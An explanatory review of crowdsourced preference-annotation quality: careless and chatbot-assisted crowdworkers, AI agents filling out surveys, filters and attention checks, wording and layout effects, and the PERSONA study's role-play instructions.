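The overall criteria are strict, and one is questionable. Participants failed if they shared a location with someone else, which honest people in the same town might do, and 46.6% of the Mechanical Turk group failed for this reason. Dropping the rule would not have closed the gap, because participants also had to say that their own data were good. Only 54.4% of the Mechanical Turk group did, so the group's score could not have been higher than that.

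By 2024 the results were worse. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people how much they agreed with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so their responses should be negatively correlated. The correlation for that pair was −0.56 on CloudResearch's Connect and −0.48 on Prolific, but +0.46 on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 27 pairs had significant positive correlations, probably because many people gave nearly the same response to everything. When Kay asked whether they were a large language model, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English".

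This kind of carelessness does less harm in a pairwise task. If the researcher randomises the sides, a worker who always clicks on the left is choosing at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. If 40% of the participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* had done this, the 60.1% preference for unmarked answers would mean that about 67% of the others preferred them. Random clicking also lowers agreement, so it can't explain why workers agree about a persona.

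*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an audit from April 2026, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies that recruit their own participants provided better data than marketplaces that combine other companies' panels, and cost less per usable response. Prolific, which recruits its own participants, funded the study, but Douglas and colleagues, who had no funding from any platform, also ranked Prolific first.

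Some warnings about Mechanical Turk were exaggerated. One research team reported that only 14 of the 529 participants (2.6%) in its mental-health survey were genuine, and readers took this as a figure for the whole marketplace. *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) points out that the team had not claimed this.

Participants who answer carefully can still be unrepresentative of the general population. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that a 2024 Prolific sample closely matched the American census on age and sex but differed substantially from a nationally representative sample in its attitudes to AI. Such differences may matter as much as carelessness in research on which chatbot answers people prefer.

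### What the filters catch

Requesters have several ways to keep out careless workers, and each also excludes some careful ones.

| Filter | Catches | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | People whose work requesters often reject | Victims of one mass rejection |
| Masters status | People Amazon's models did not rate highly | Everyone who joined after 2019 |
| Qualification test | People who can't or won't do the task | Careful people who disagree with the answer key |
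| Attention check | People who are not reading at that moment | People who find the check ambiguous |
| Minimum time | Very fast clicking | Quick readers, and people who see at once that one answer is bad |
| Written justification | Blank, copied or irrelevant replies | People who write poorly or can't explain a real preference |

Approval rates became a weak filter partly because academics usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, however bad the data. A careless worker can therefore keep a high rating, as Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*. Kay's results fit this explanation. Among Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval rates above 95%, 61% failed at least one of three common carelessness checks, compared with 47% in his unfiltered group. CloudResearch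 assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers directly and put about 65,000 on a blocked list, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*.

Attention checks that are too easy let careless workers pass. Almost everyone in the study by Douglas and colleagues could multiply three by four, including many who failed other tests. Even after Kay removed everyone who failed his checks, two-thirds of the contradictory pairs in the unfiltered group still had significant positive correlations. A persona task could include a question about the nurse's age, but a correct answer would show only that the worker had read the description.

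Harder attention checks can fail people who are paying attention. Jonell and colleagues twice showed participants the same video side by side with itself and expected them to report no difference. Of the 72 participants, 32 (44%) failed at least once, though nearly all had passed the explicit checks. The laboratory group did no better than the others. People asked to compare two things seem inclined to find a difference.

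A minimum completion time screens out only the fastest workers. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, the median time was almost the same on Mechanical Turk (618 seconds) and Prolific (625 seconds), even though data quality differed between the two platforms.

### A qualification test that selects for taste

Qualification tests work well when a task has right answers, but preference tasks usually have none, so the requester has to use somebody's choices as the answer key. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1.17 million image comparisons to train a model that scores AI-generated pictures, and used the choices of 20 professional artists to test annotators. The artists had judged 600 pairs, and annotators had to match their choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random.

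The test stops nearly all random clickers, who would pass only 0.6% of the time. But a careful person whose taste matches the artists' on 70% of pairs would pass only 24% of the time, and one who matches on 60% would pass 5%. The artists reached an "80% convergence rate". If this means a typical artist agreed with the majority on 80% of the pairs, more than a third of the artists would have failed the test.

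The test has a large effect on a mixed group. Suppose 70% of applicants have tastes that match the artists' on 85% of pairs, and the other 30% match on 60%. After the test, the second group's share falls to about 3%. Agreement among the annotators rises even though none of them has become more careful.

Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair. They report 76.5% agreement, compared with 59.9% for an earlier dataset, HPDv2, and present this as evidence of reliability. The test probably contributed to the higher agreement, but the new dataset also included high-quality photographs and images from newer generators, so some pairs may have been easier to judge. For training, they used only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' verdict, which removed many of the remaining disagreements.

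A persona task could go wrong in the same way. If workers are asked to play a retired nurse and the researcher writes the answer key, the test selects workers who share the researcher's idea of a retired nurse. Using real retired nurses' answers as the key selects workers who can predict those nurses' answers, at least on the tested pairs.

### How much annotators read

Another way to study effort is to record how people read. For PreferRead, the dataset behind *Tracing How Annotators Think* (November 2025), 300 Prolific participants judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people per pair. Participants had to move the mouse over the blurred text to read it. Each person judged ten pairs and received $3.

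Participants spent a measurable time on about 55% of the words in the answers. Readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the", so participants didn't necessarily ignore the rest. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than in the one they chose (16). They may have stopped reading an answer once they saw it was worse, or they may have rejected some answers without reaching the good part.

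Participants reread something in 54% of the comparisons. They returned to the chosen answer in 38% of cases, the rejected answer in 25% and the user's question in 26%. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose, as if to confirm their decision.

These traces also suggest that slower work is not always better. Pairs of participants who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers, which suggests that they found the choice hard. Participants read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%), so two people who judge by the opening lines can agree as readily as two who read to the end.

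The blurred display made reading slower and more deliberate than usual, so people may skip even more in ordinary tasks. The same method could show whether workers ever reread a persona's description.

### How many workers use chatbots

Until late 2022, careless workers usually produced visibly bad text. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of how far chatbots had changed this. Around 1 June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries written before ChatGPT from summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. Of the 46 new summaries, it labelled 15 as AI-written at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, which gives the well-known estimate of 33% to 46%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% intervals run from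 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records supported the result. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, and the classifier labelled the other five as human. However, the researchers had deliberately picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). About a third of the 168 participants appeared to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, combining requests not to use AI with practical obstacles to using it. The table gives the estimated rate of AI use.

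| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request for the participant's "own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the rate of AI use by almost half. PERSONA's ban on chatbots was a direct request. Asking people afterwards was much less useful, because only 11 of the 31 participants who had left clear traces of AI use admitted it. Participants who received a direct request also left more key information out of their summaries, and disabling copy and paste removed one of the best signs of AI use.

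Later figures don't form a clear trend, because the tasks and methods differ. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared keystrokes with submitted text for 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, even though the studies tried to deter AI use. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but copying the question does not prove chatbot use.

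All these studies involved writing tasks. A worker who only has to click on the better of two answers gains less from a chatbot, since pasting both answers into it could take longer than choosing. AI use may be rarer in simple preference tasks, but it is harder to detect because a click leaves no text to analyse.

### Automated respondents

A worker who asks a chatbot for help still takes part in the survey, but an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, can complete all of it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent and argued that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it. The agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

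Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a platform undetected. An agent on a platform would also need an account with a believable history and would have to get past checks on its device and behaviour. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood's demonstration of what an agent can do doesn't establish how many are actually taking surveys.

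The two main attempts to count AI agents disagree. In the April 2026 audit, between 11% and 16% of Mechanical Turk responses came from apparent agents, and no other platform exceeded 1%. The flagged answers were poor, while real AI agents outperformed humans on nearly every measure, so the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector had correctly identified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, so this result is little evidence that the detector would catch agents built to avoid detection. Westwood also complained that outside researchers could not test Prolific's tool.

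Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested participants on seven platforms. According to the preprint, between 6% and 41% of participants on each platform failed the AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If online participants failed by mistake at that same 2.4% rate, the true range of AI use would be about 4% to 40%. But they may well fail by mistake more often, because people taking a survey at home are probably less attentive than people in a room with a researcher.

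Unusual response patterns are also weak evidence of bots. One research group suggested, based on response timing, that bots had entered its Prolific data. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the group accepted a critic's demonstration that the timing patterns were not enough to establish that bots were present.

Prolific verifies participants' identities and runs more than 50 checks before admitting them, according to its chief executive, Bradley, in *AI agent debate*. Since May 2025 it has also offered a check on open-ended answers that covers more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs. In February 2026 it added a check for automated browsers that works with any type of question, including a choice between two answers.

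Prolific's *Authenticity checks* gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the first of these checks. Even at this low rate, the share of flagged participants who are innocent depends on how common AI use is. If the check catches everyone who uses AI, about 6% of the people it flags will be innocent when 9% of participants use AI, and 37% when only 1% do. In the second case, a requester who automatically rejects everyone flagged would punish many honest workers.

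### Written justifications

Requesters often ask workers to explain their choices in a sentence or two. This used to be a good test because a relevant explanation was hard to write without reading both answers. Automated programs failed it, and careless workers saved little time by faking an explanation. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as former best practice for spotting non-human replies.

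A chatbot can now write a convincing explanation for whichever answer a worker picks. The worker may have read both answers, chosen one and asked the chatbot for help with the wording. The worker may also have clicked at random and asked the chatbot to defend the result, or let the chatbot choose. The explanation could be identical in all three cases, and a close reading may not show which one happened. In a study cited by *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, people recognised AI-written text only about 40% of the time.

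Keystroke records can show that a worker typed the explanation for a choice, but not who made the choice. Asking for an explanation may even increase AI use, because workers then have to write something instead of just clicking. Requesters who favour workers with the best explanations may end up selecting chatbot users. In the 2025 keystroke study, participants who appeared to have outsourced their writing outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, although their questionnaire answers were less consistent.

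The content of AI-written text is also a problem for persona tasks. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared AI-written answers with human ones from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. If several workers ask a chatbot what a retired nurse would prefer, the stereotype they submit may come from the model rather than the workers.

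Workers using the same chatbot would also make the data look more reliable. Suppose any two workers agree on 65% of pairs when they choose for themselves. If a third of them start using the same chatbot, which always makes the same choice on a given pair and agrees with the other workers 65% of the time, average agreement rises to 69%.

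## Experiments on instructions and task layout

Even honest and attentive workers may answer differently if the requester changes the wording or layout of a task. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a task that differ in one feature, such as the question, the number of screens or the labels on the answers. Few of the experiments below used chatbot answers and none used personas, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in a persona task than of how large the effects would be.

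### Changing the question

The most detailed work on wording used a driving game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short paths across a grid. A driver loses a point for an ordinary move, gains one for a coin, wins 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers could check which standard their choices followed. One standard was the number of points collected along the path. The other was regret, which measures how far the path fell short of the best possible driving:

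$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{points on the path} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

$V^*$ is the best score a driver can still get from a position. A path that picks up coins while heading away from the destination can score more points than another path and still have higher regret.

In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, researchers showed one group each path's points, another group its regret, and a control group neither. They didn't tell participants to use the numbers. In a second experiment, on Prolific, they taught people to calculate one of the two figures and base their choices on it. A third experiment, also on Prolific, changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour points, and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret.

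The table shows how often choices fitted each standard, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers were steering towards that standard.

| What changed | People per group | Fitted points | Fitted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
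| Question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying a number had a large effect even when participants weren't told to use it. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices about ten percentage points towards the points standard, but asking about decision-making made no difference, probably because people asked which path they "prefer" already tend to choose based on regret.

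The wording result is fragile. Each group had nine people who made up to 50 choices each, and the significance test on these percentages (p = 0.016) treats the choices as independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the same person's choices would make the result non-significant. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants, mostly for misunderstanding the game. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but one of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

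A follow-up added tunnels that sent the driver to a random place. One new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge by how things turned out. It had no significant effect of that kind, but significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. Requesters evidently can't predict a question's effect just by reading it.

Rewording the material can also change ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points out of 100, but the survey included only two such pairs of prompts, and the shift was significant for just one.

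### Examples and clear instructions

People tend to imitate the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions that crowdworkers wrote for language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one simple pattern, such as starting with "How long", and about 60% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern. In QUOREF, a reading-comprehension dataset, a pattern found in 36% of the examples appeared in nearly 60% of the questions.

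These figures don't show that the examples caused the repetition, since questions about durations often use "How long" anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with or without examples. The share of "How long" questions was 68% with examples and 38% without, and the share of "What is the name" questions was 32% with examples and 8% without.

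There were only ten students, and they were writing questions rather than judging answers. But an example in a preference task may influence workers even more, because it often shows which answer to pick. If the instructions illustrate the nurse persona with a nurse choosing the shorter answer, workers who choose short answers for her may only be following the example.

In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) used Mechanical Turk to test some of the advice requesters get about writing clear instructions. They wrote eight versions of a job in which workers extracted information from a picture and entered a shortened web address. The control version broke seven common recommendations, and each of the others followed exactly one. Fifteen workers did each version, for $0.75.

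No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy. Wu and Quinn did find that workers whose instructions named the tools to use or gave examples were 40 to 50 percentage points more accurate than those whose version only made sure that each question could be answered independently. They also report a significant 40-point gap between naming tools and explaining the grounds for rejection, but their table of differences from the control puts the gap at 33 points at most, which would not be significant.

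The clearest effect was on who took the job. When the instructions explained what work the requester would accept or reject, the share of workers who accepted the HIT after previewing it was 45 percentage points lower than in the control group. Wu and Quinn attribute the difference to length, because this version had 199 words and the others averaged 91. Reading about rejection may also have deterred workers who protect their approval rates, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, adding warnings may change which workers take the job as well as how well they understand it.

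The task had a correct answer, so the study offers no direct evidence about preferences. Workers can learn what the requester wants from a good example of a shortened address, but in a preference task an example may influence what they prefer.

### One screen or several

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) changed only how the questions were arranged. They recruited 917 Americans on Prolific to say whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Five randomly assigned groups judged the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet in each group.

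| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People used each label least often when both questions were on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. In the two layouts where people went through all the tweets twice, they gave fewer positive answers to whichever question came second, possibly because they were tired.

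Some of the smaller differences are doubtful. People labelled tweets as hate speech 1.4 percentage points more often when that question came first for each tweet. The researchers report this as highly significant (t = 5.93), but the raw percentages would give a z-score of only about 2 even if every answer were independent, and they probably weren't, because each person judged up to 50 tweets. The 6.7-point gap between the lowest and highest rates of hate speech labels is much harder to attribute to chance. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a larger order effect. People in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

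Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on each group's answers. The classifiers did no better on test data from their own layout than on test data from the others. The layout changed how readily people applied a label, but these results give little evidence that it changed the label's meaning in a way a classifier could learn.

The study can't show which layout gave more accurate labels, because there are no agreed correct labels for hate speech. Researchers who want both the worker's own preference and the persona's face a similar choice of layout. If both questions are on one screen, some workers may click the same answer twice, while others may make their answers differ because they assume they should.

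### Which answer comes first

Randomising which answer comes first stops position from favouring one system overall, but it doesn't remove the effect on individual choices. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, showed people two chatbot answers one after the other. On a scale of 1 to 100, the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on average. The difference is small compared with the gaps people reported when they clearly preferred one answer, but it could decide a close pair. If half of the workers see A first and half see B first, the tendency to favour the second answer makes some of them disagree.

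Earlier items can also affect how workers judge later ones. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. One of them noticed that texts seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is only one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. In a persona task, a worker who has just chosen on behalf of a teenager might exaggerate the age of a nurse persona in the next pair.

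### Allowing a tie

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to choose the better of two long AI-written research reports, with no option to declare a tie. In pilot studies, the researchers had noticed that when annotators could declare ties, the borderline pairs became the noisiest part of the data. They give no figures for this, and the noise may simply reflect how close those pairs were.

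*Same Words, Different Judgments* offers some evidence that ties are meaningful. Participants rated both answers, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Among people who read the answers, the two ratings differed by an average of only 3.3 points when they declared a tie, compared with 41.7 when they chose a winner. A forced choice would have recorded both cases as preferences. Even with a tie option, the slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

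None of these studies randomly assigned people to forms with and without a tie option, so they can't show how the option itself changes the other answers. There is reason to expect forced choice to cause more trouble in persona tasks, though, because the persona may not help workers choose. The description of a retired nurse, for example, may be no help in choosing between two answers about car tyres. Suppose the description matters for half the pairs, and workers agree on 90% of those. If they guess on the rest, overall agreement will be 70%. If they all rely on a stereotype and assume she wants the simpler answer, it will be 95%.

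### Reading and listening

Broukhim and colleagues mainly studied whether people judge the same words differently when they hear them. They used a speech program to read aloud the answers from 100 PRISM exchanges. Of the 94 Prolific participants in the analysis, some read the answers and the rest listened, and each person rated the answers to about 20 prompts. Each answer received eight to ten ratings in each format.

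Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Speech may not explain all of the disagreement, because two groups of readers would not match perfectly either. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If those figures applied to the difference between two answers, groups with identical tastes would pick the same winner about 78% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some of that reliability comes from certain prompts getting better answers than others. But a separate test found that the format affected preferences differently from prompt to prompt, with no overall shift in one direction.

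Listeners were less impressed by length than readers were. When listeners declared a winner, the average gap between their ratings was 27.9 points, compared with 41.7 for readers. In written explanations, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers wrote more about "detail".

Follow-up tests suggest that the voice explains part of this. With a more expressive voice, the gap that listeners needed before declaring a winner moved about 61% of the way towards the readers' level. That voice also differed in speaker and speed, so expressiveness may not have been the cause. The answers were written to be read, so the result may not apply to answers written for speech.

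### Labels on the answers

Workers also react to what they believe about an answer's author. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to choose between human and AI texts in three kinds of task. One group saw no labels, another saw the correct labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and a third saw these labels swapped without being told. They collected 16,200 judgements.

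| Share choosing the text a human wrote | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Changing the label on the same text from "AI" to "Human" raised its share by 32 to 37 percentage points. The preference of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is a relative increase. Compared with no labels, true labels raised the human texts' share by about 15 or 16 points.

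Before choosing, the group without labels also had to guess which text a human had written, so its task differed in more than the labels. The comparison between true and swapped labels doesn't have this problem. The reason the labels worked is harder to determine. Some workers may dislike AI writing, but a label also lets people in a hurry choose without reading. The researchers excluded responses that took less than 20 seconds, but they required an approval rate of only 80%, which would have admitted many careless workers.

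Zhu and colleagues also tested the unlabelled judgements for bias. Their test combined the position of the preferred text with workers' guesses about who wrote it, and it found a significant imbalance, though this mattered far less than the labels. If the test covered all 5,400 unlabelled judgements, workers would have chosen the favoured side only about 54% of the time, even if position caused the whole imbalance.

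### Short guidance and long guidelines

Anthropic's 2022 guidance was short and left most of the judgement to crowdworkers, while Lv and colleagues gave their annotators several pages of guidelines.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | Lv and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Mostly Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification | 16 people with at least a master's degree |
| Criteria | Workers' own idea of helpful and harmless | Four defined dimensions |
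| Answer | Eight-point scale, no ties | Two options, no ties, and a written reason |
| Check before starting | Quality of workers' conversations | At least 80% agreement with the researchers on 20 practice pairs |
| Agreement | About 63% with researchers | Batches reviewed if Fleiss' kappa is below 0.4 |

The four dimensions in the 2026 guidelines are alignment with what the user asked for, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The guidelines list good and bad signs for each, with bad signs including padding for usefulness and contradictions between sections for coherence. Annotators must note what the question requires, read each report in full, and reread the two side by side before deciding. The suggested time is 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers reassign pairs that took less than three minutes. The guidelines also warn against rewarding length, formatting or the number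 of citations for their own sake.

The guidelines set no fixed weights for the dimensions because the researchers want to learn how people trade them off. But under the same guidelines, annotators should prioritise alignment, then usefulness, then completeness, then coherence when the dimensions conflict. Weights only matter when the dimensions conflict, so this order settles many of the trade-offs the researchers wanted to observe. If annotators follow it strictly, the order is more rigid than weights, because a slight advantage in alignment would beat any advantage in completeness. The guidelines also call for a holistic judgement, so two conscientious annotators could apply the order differently.

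The rules for combining votes also hide some disagreement. At least three annotators judge each pair, and the researchers discard the pair if a fourth vote leaves no majority. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, so the rule makes most sense if a two-to-one split triggers the fourth vote. In that case, a pair would still have a 62.5% chance of getting a label even if each annotator were equally likely to choose either option.

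The 2026 project's annotators had more education, spent longer on each pair and had passed a test of agreement with the researchers, so the project's higher standard of agreement can't be credited to its longer guidelines. A fair test would randomly assign similar workers short or long instructions for the same pairs.

### Rules or workers' own values

Detailed rules suit a developer who already knows what a good answer is. For example, if an AI system should never invent a source, it makes little sense to let each worker decide how much invented sources matter. Asking workers to judge each criterion separately can also help them agree, as it did in *Safe RLHF*.

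The driving game shows roughly how much training might increase agreement. Before training, 68.8% of choices matched the regret standard. After training, about 75% matched the standard people had learned, whichever it was. If people depart from a standard independently of one another, these rates imply that agreement between two people rose from about 57% to 63%. For people trained on points, training mostly changed what they agreed about, rather than how much they agreed.

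Open questions are better for finding out what workers value, because a shared rule can hide their differences, but they don't directly reveal fixed preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating such judgements as survey measurements, and cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their preferences. Workers may therefore make up their answers to open questions on the spot.

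Separating rules about procedure from rules about taste helps in persona tasks. Asking workers to read both answers in full makes careless choices less likely without dictating what a persona, such as a nurse, would prefer. If requesters told workers that older people value simplicity, workers would agree more often because they would be applying the requester's stereotype.

### Wording a persona

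Of these experiments, *Activating the Annotator* (2026) came closest to changing the perspective from which people judge. It compared a control version with an elicitation designed to make people draw on lived experience. Sixty people completed the elicitation and 44 completed the control, and each judged ten of 30 items. Average harm ratings were 3.12 with the elicitation and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029).

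The subgroup results are more informative for persona research. The elicitation raised harm ratings by 0.28 among people with relevant lived experience and by 0.40 among those without it. If it had worked only by bringing out relevant experience, it should have had little effect on people who had none. It may have made everyone think harder about harm, or encouraged them to give the answer that seemed to be expected.

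Ratings were also more spread out with the elicitation than without it. Their entropy, a measure of spread, was 2.05 bits with it and 1.88 without. Some of that difference could be due to sample size, because each item had about 20 ratings with the elicitation and 15 without it, and entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered a roleplayed question for their driving game, "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?", which asks people to predict someone else's choice. The researchers voted for the question about decision-making instead, so they did not test whether mentioning an expert would change the answers.

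In another driving study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers showed people videos of a simulated car driving safely or unsafely, then asked them to compare pairs of clips. People's beliefs about the car's abilities affected which behaviour they preferred. Similarly, if workers choosing for the nurse assume she can't follow a technical answer, they may choose the simple one even when they think she would like more detail.

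Workers given the same description of a retired nurse could answer differently depending on whether they are told to "choose as her", "predict which she would choose" or "choose what would be best for her". Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning workers to these wordings and comparing their choices with those of real retired nurses.

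## Persona tasks as workers saw them

Researchers have asked people to choose as if they were a persona, to predict the persona's choice, or to pick what serves the persona best, sometimes without separating these tasks. PERSONA is a useful case because the full instructions that workers read are published.

Testing a chatbot on people with different values is slow when every new version needs new human judgements. In *PERSONA* (2025; preprint 2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues tried to replace those people with invented personas played by GPT-4. To check whether GPT-4 played the personas as a human would, they recruited 80 people on Prolific to play the same kind of role.

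### Invented people and rewritten answers

The researchers took some attributes directly from census survey records of individual Americans. They added randomly generated personality scores and had GPT-4 write the more open-ended details, such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also discarded about 8.5% of the combinations as inconsistent. This was meant to remove impossible people, such as children with huge salaries, but it may also have removed people who were merely unusual, making the remaining personas more stereotypical.

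This left 1,586 personas, with 33 possible attributes. Two are printed in full. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is a Democrat, gardens, uses hand gestures and has "Extremely High" openness. The other is a ten-year-old who is "Too young to have political views" and hums while concentrating.

The questions came from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 selected those likely to divide opinion, and the researchers matched them with personas at random so that an AI system couldn't learn to link certain topics with certain groups. But this meant a persona's description might have nothing to do with the question, and someone could have to choose a political answer on behalf of the ten-year-old.

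For each question, GPT-4 first wrote an answer without seeing the persona. It then received the persona and rewrote the answer to reflect that person's values. In the dataset, the rewritten answer counts as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

The human study used 20 personas, each with the same number of attributes, including core values and tastes in entertainment. Four workers played each persona, and each worker played only one. Each worker made ten choices, for a total of 800. For each persona, the researchers used three of the four sets of choices and took the majority on each question, which gave them 200 choices to compare with GPT-4's. The fourth worker was there in case they needed to drop a set, but the paper gives no rule for deciding which one to drop. If they dropped whoever disagreed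 most with the others, the remaining three would show more agreement than the original four.

Giving each worker a single persona kept earlier personas from influencing later choices. But no worker judged the same two answers for different personas, so the study can't show whether the choices would have changed with the persona.

### The instructions, line by line

The task opened by telling workers they would "role-play as a specific persona". Five numbered instructions followed, and then a reminder.

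According to the first instruction, workers would see a description of someone who "may or may not actually exist". They had to put themselves into the "mindset of a person with those attributes". That could be any of the many people who fit the description, so the natural choice is to imagine a typical one.

None of the personas described a real person. The researchers had combined attributes from real census respondents with generated ones, so workers' guesses could not be checked against a real person's answers.

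The second instruction introduced the questions as hypothetical ones "that a person could ask". Workers had to select the answer that someone "with the attributes that you are impersonating would prefer". Impersonating someone means acting as them, while working out what they "would prefer" means predicting their choice, and the two can lead to different answers being selected. A worker who imagines being the retired nurse of seventy might find a long answer about her prescriptions tiring, while one who tries to predict her choice might reason that she spent decades reading about medicines and would want the detail.

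The third instruction asked workers to justify each choice in a text box and let them change their minds while writing. If neither answer was clearly better, they had to pick "the one that is most likely", which is again a prediction. They also had to explain why their choice was "correct", although there was no answer key. Letting workers change their minds may help them notice mistakes, but it may also lead them to choose the answer that is easier to defend.

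The fourth instruction read, "The better your reasoning, the bigger your bonus will be." The simplest way to write a convincing reason is to connect a listed attribute with something in one of the answers. A worker might suspect that a particular keen gardener would find an answer that mentions plants patronising, but it is easier to argue that the gardener would like it. The bonus was probably meant to encourage effort, but it may also have encouraged stereotypes. The study had no group without a bonus, so it can't show how large this effect was.

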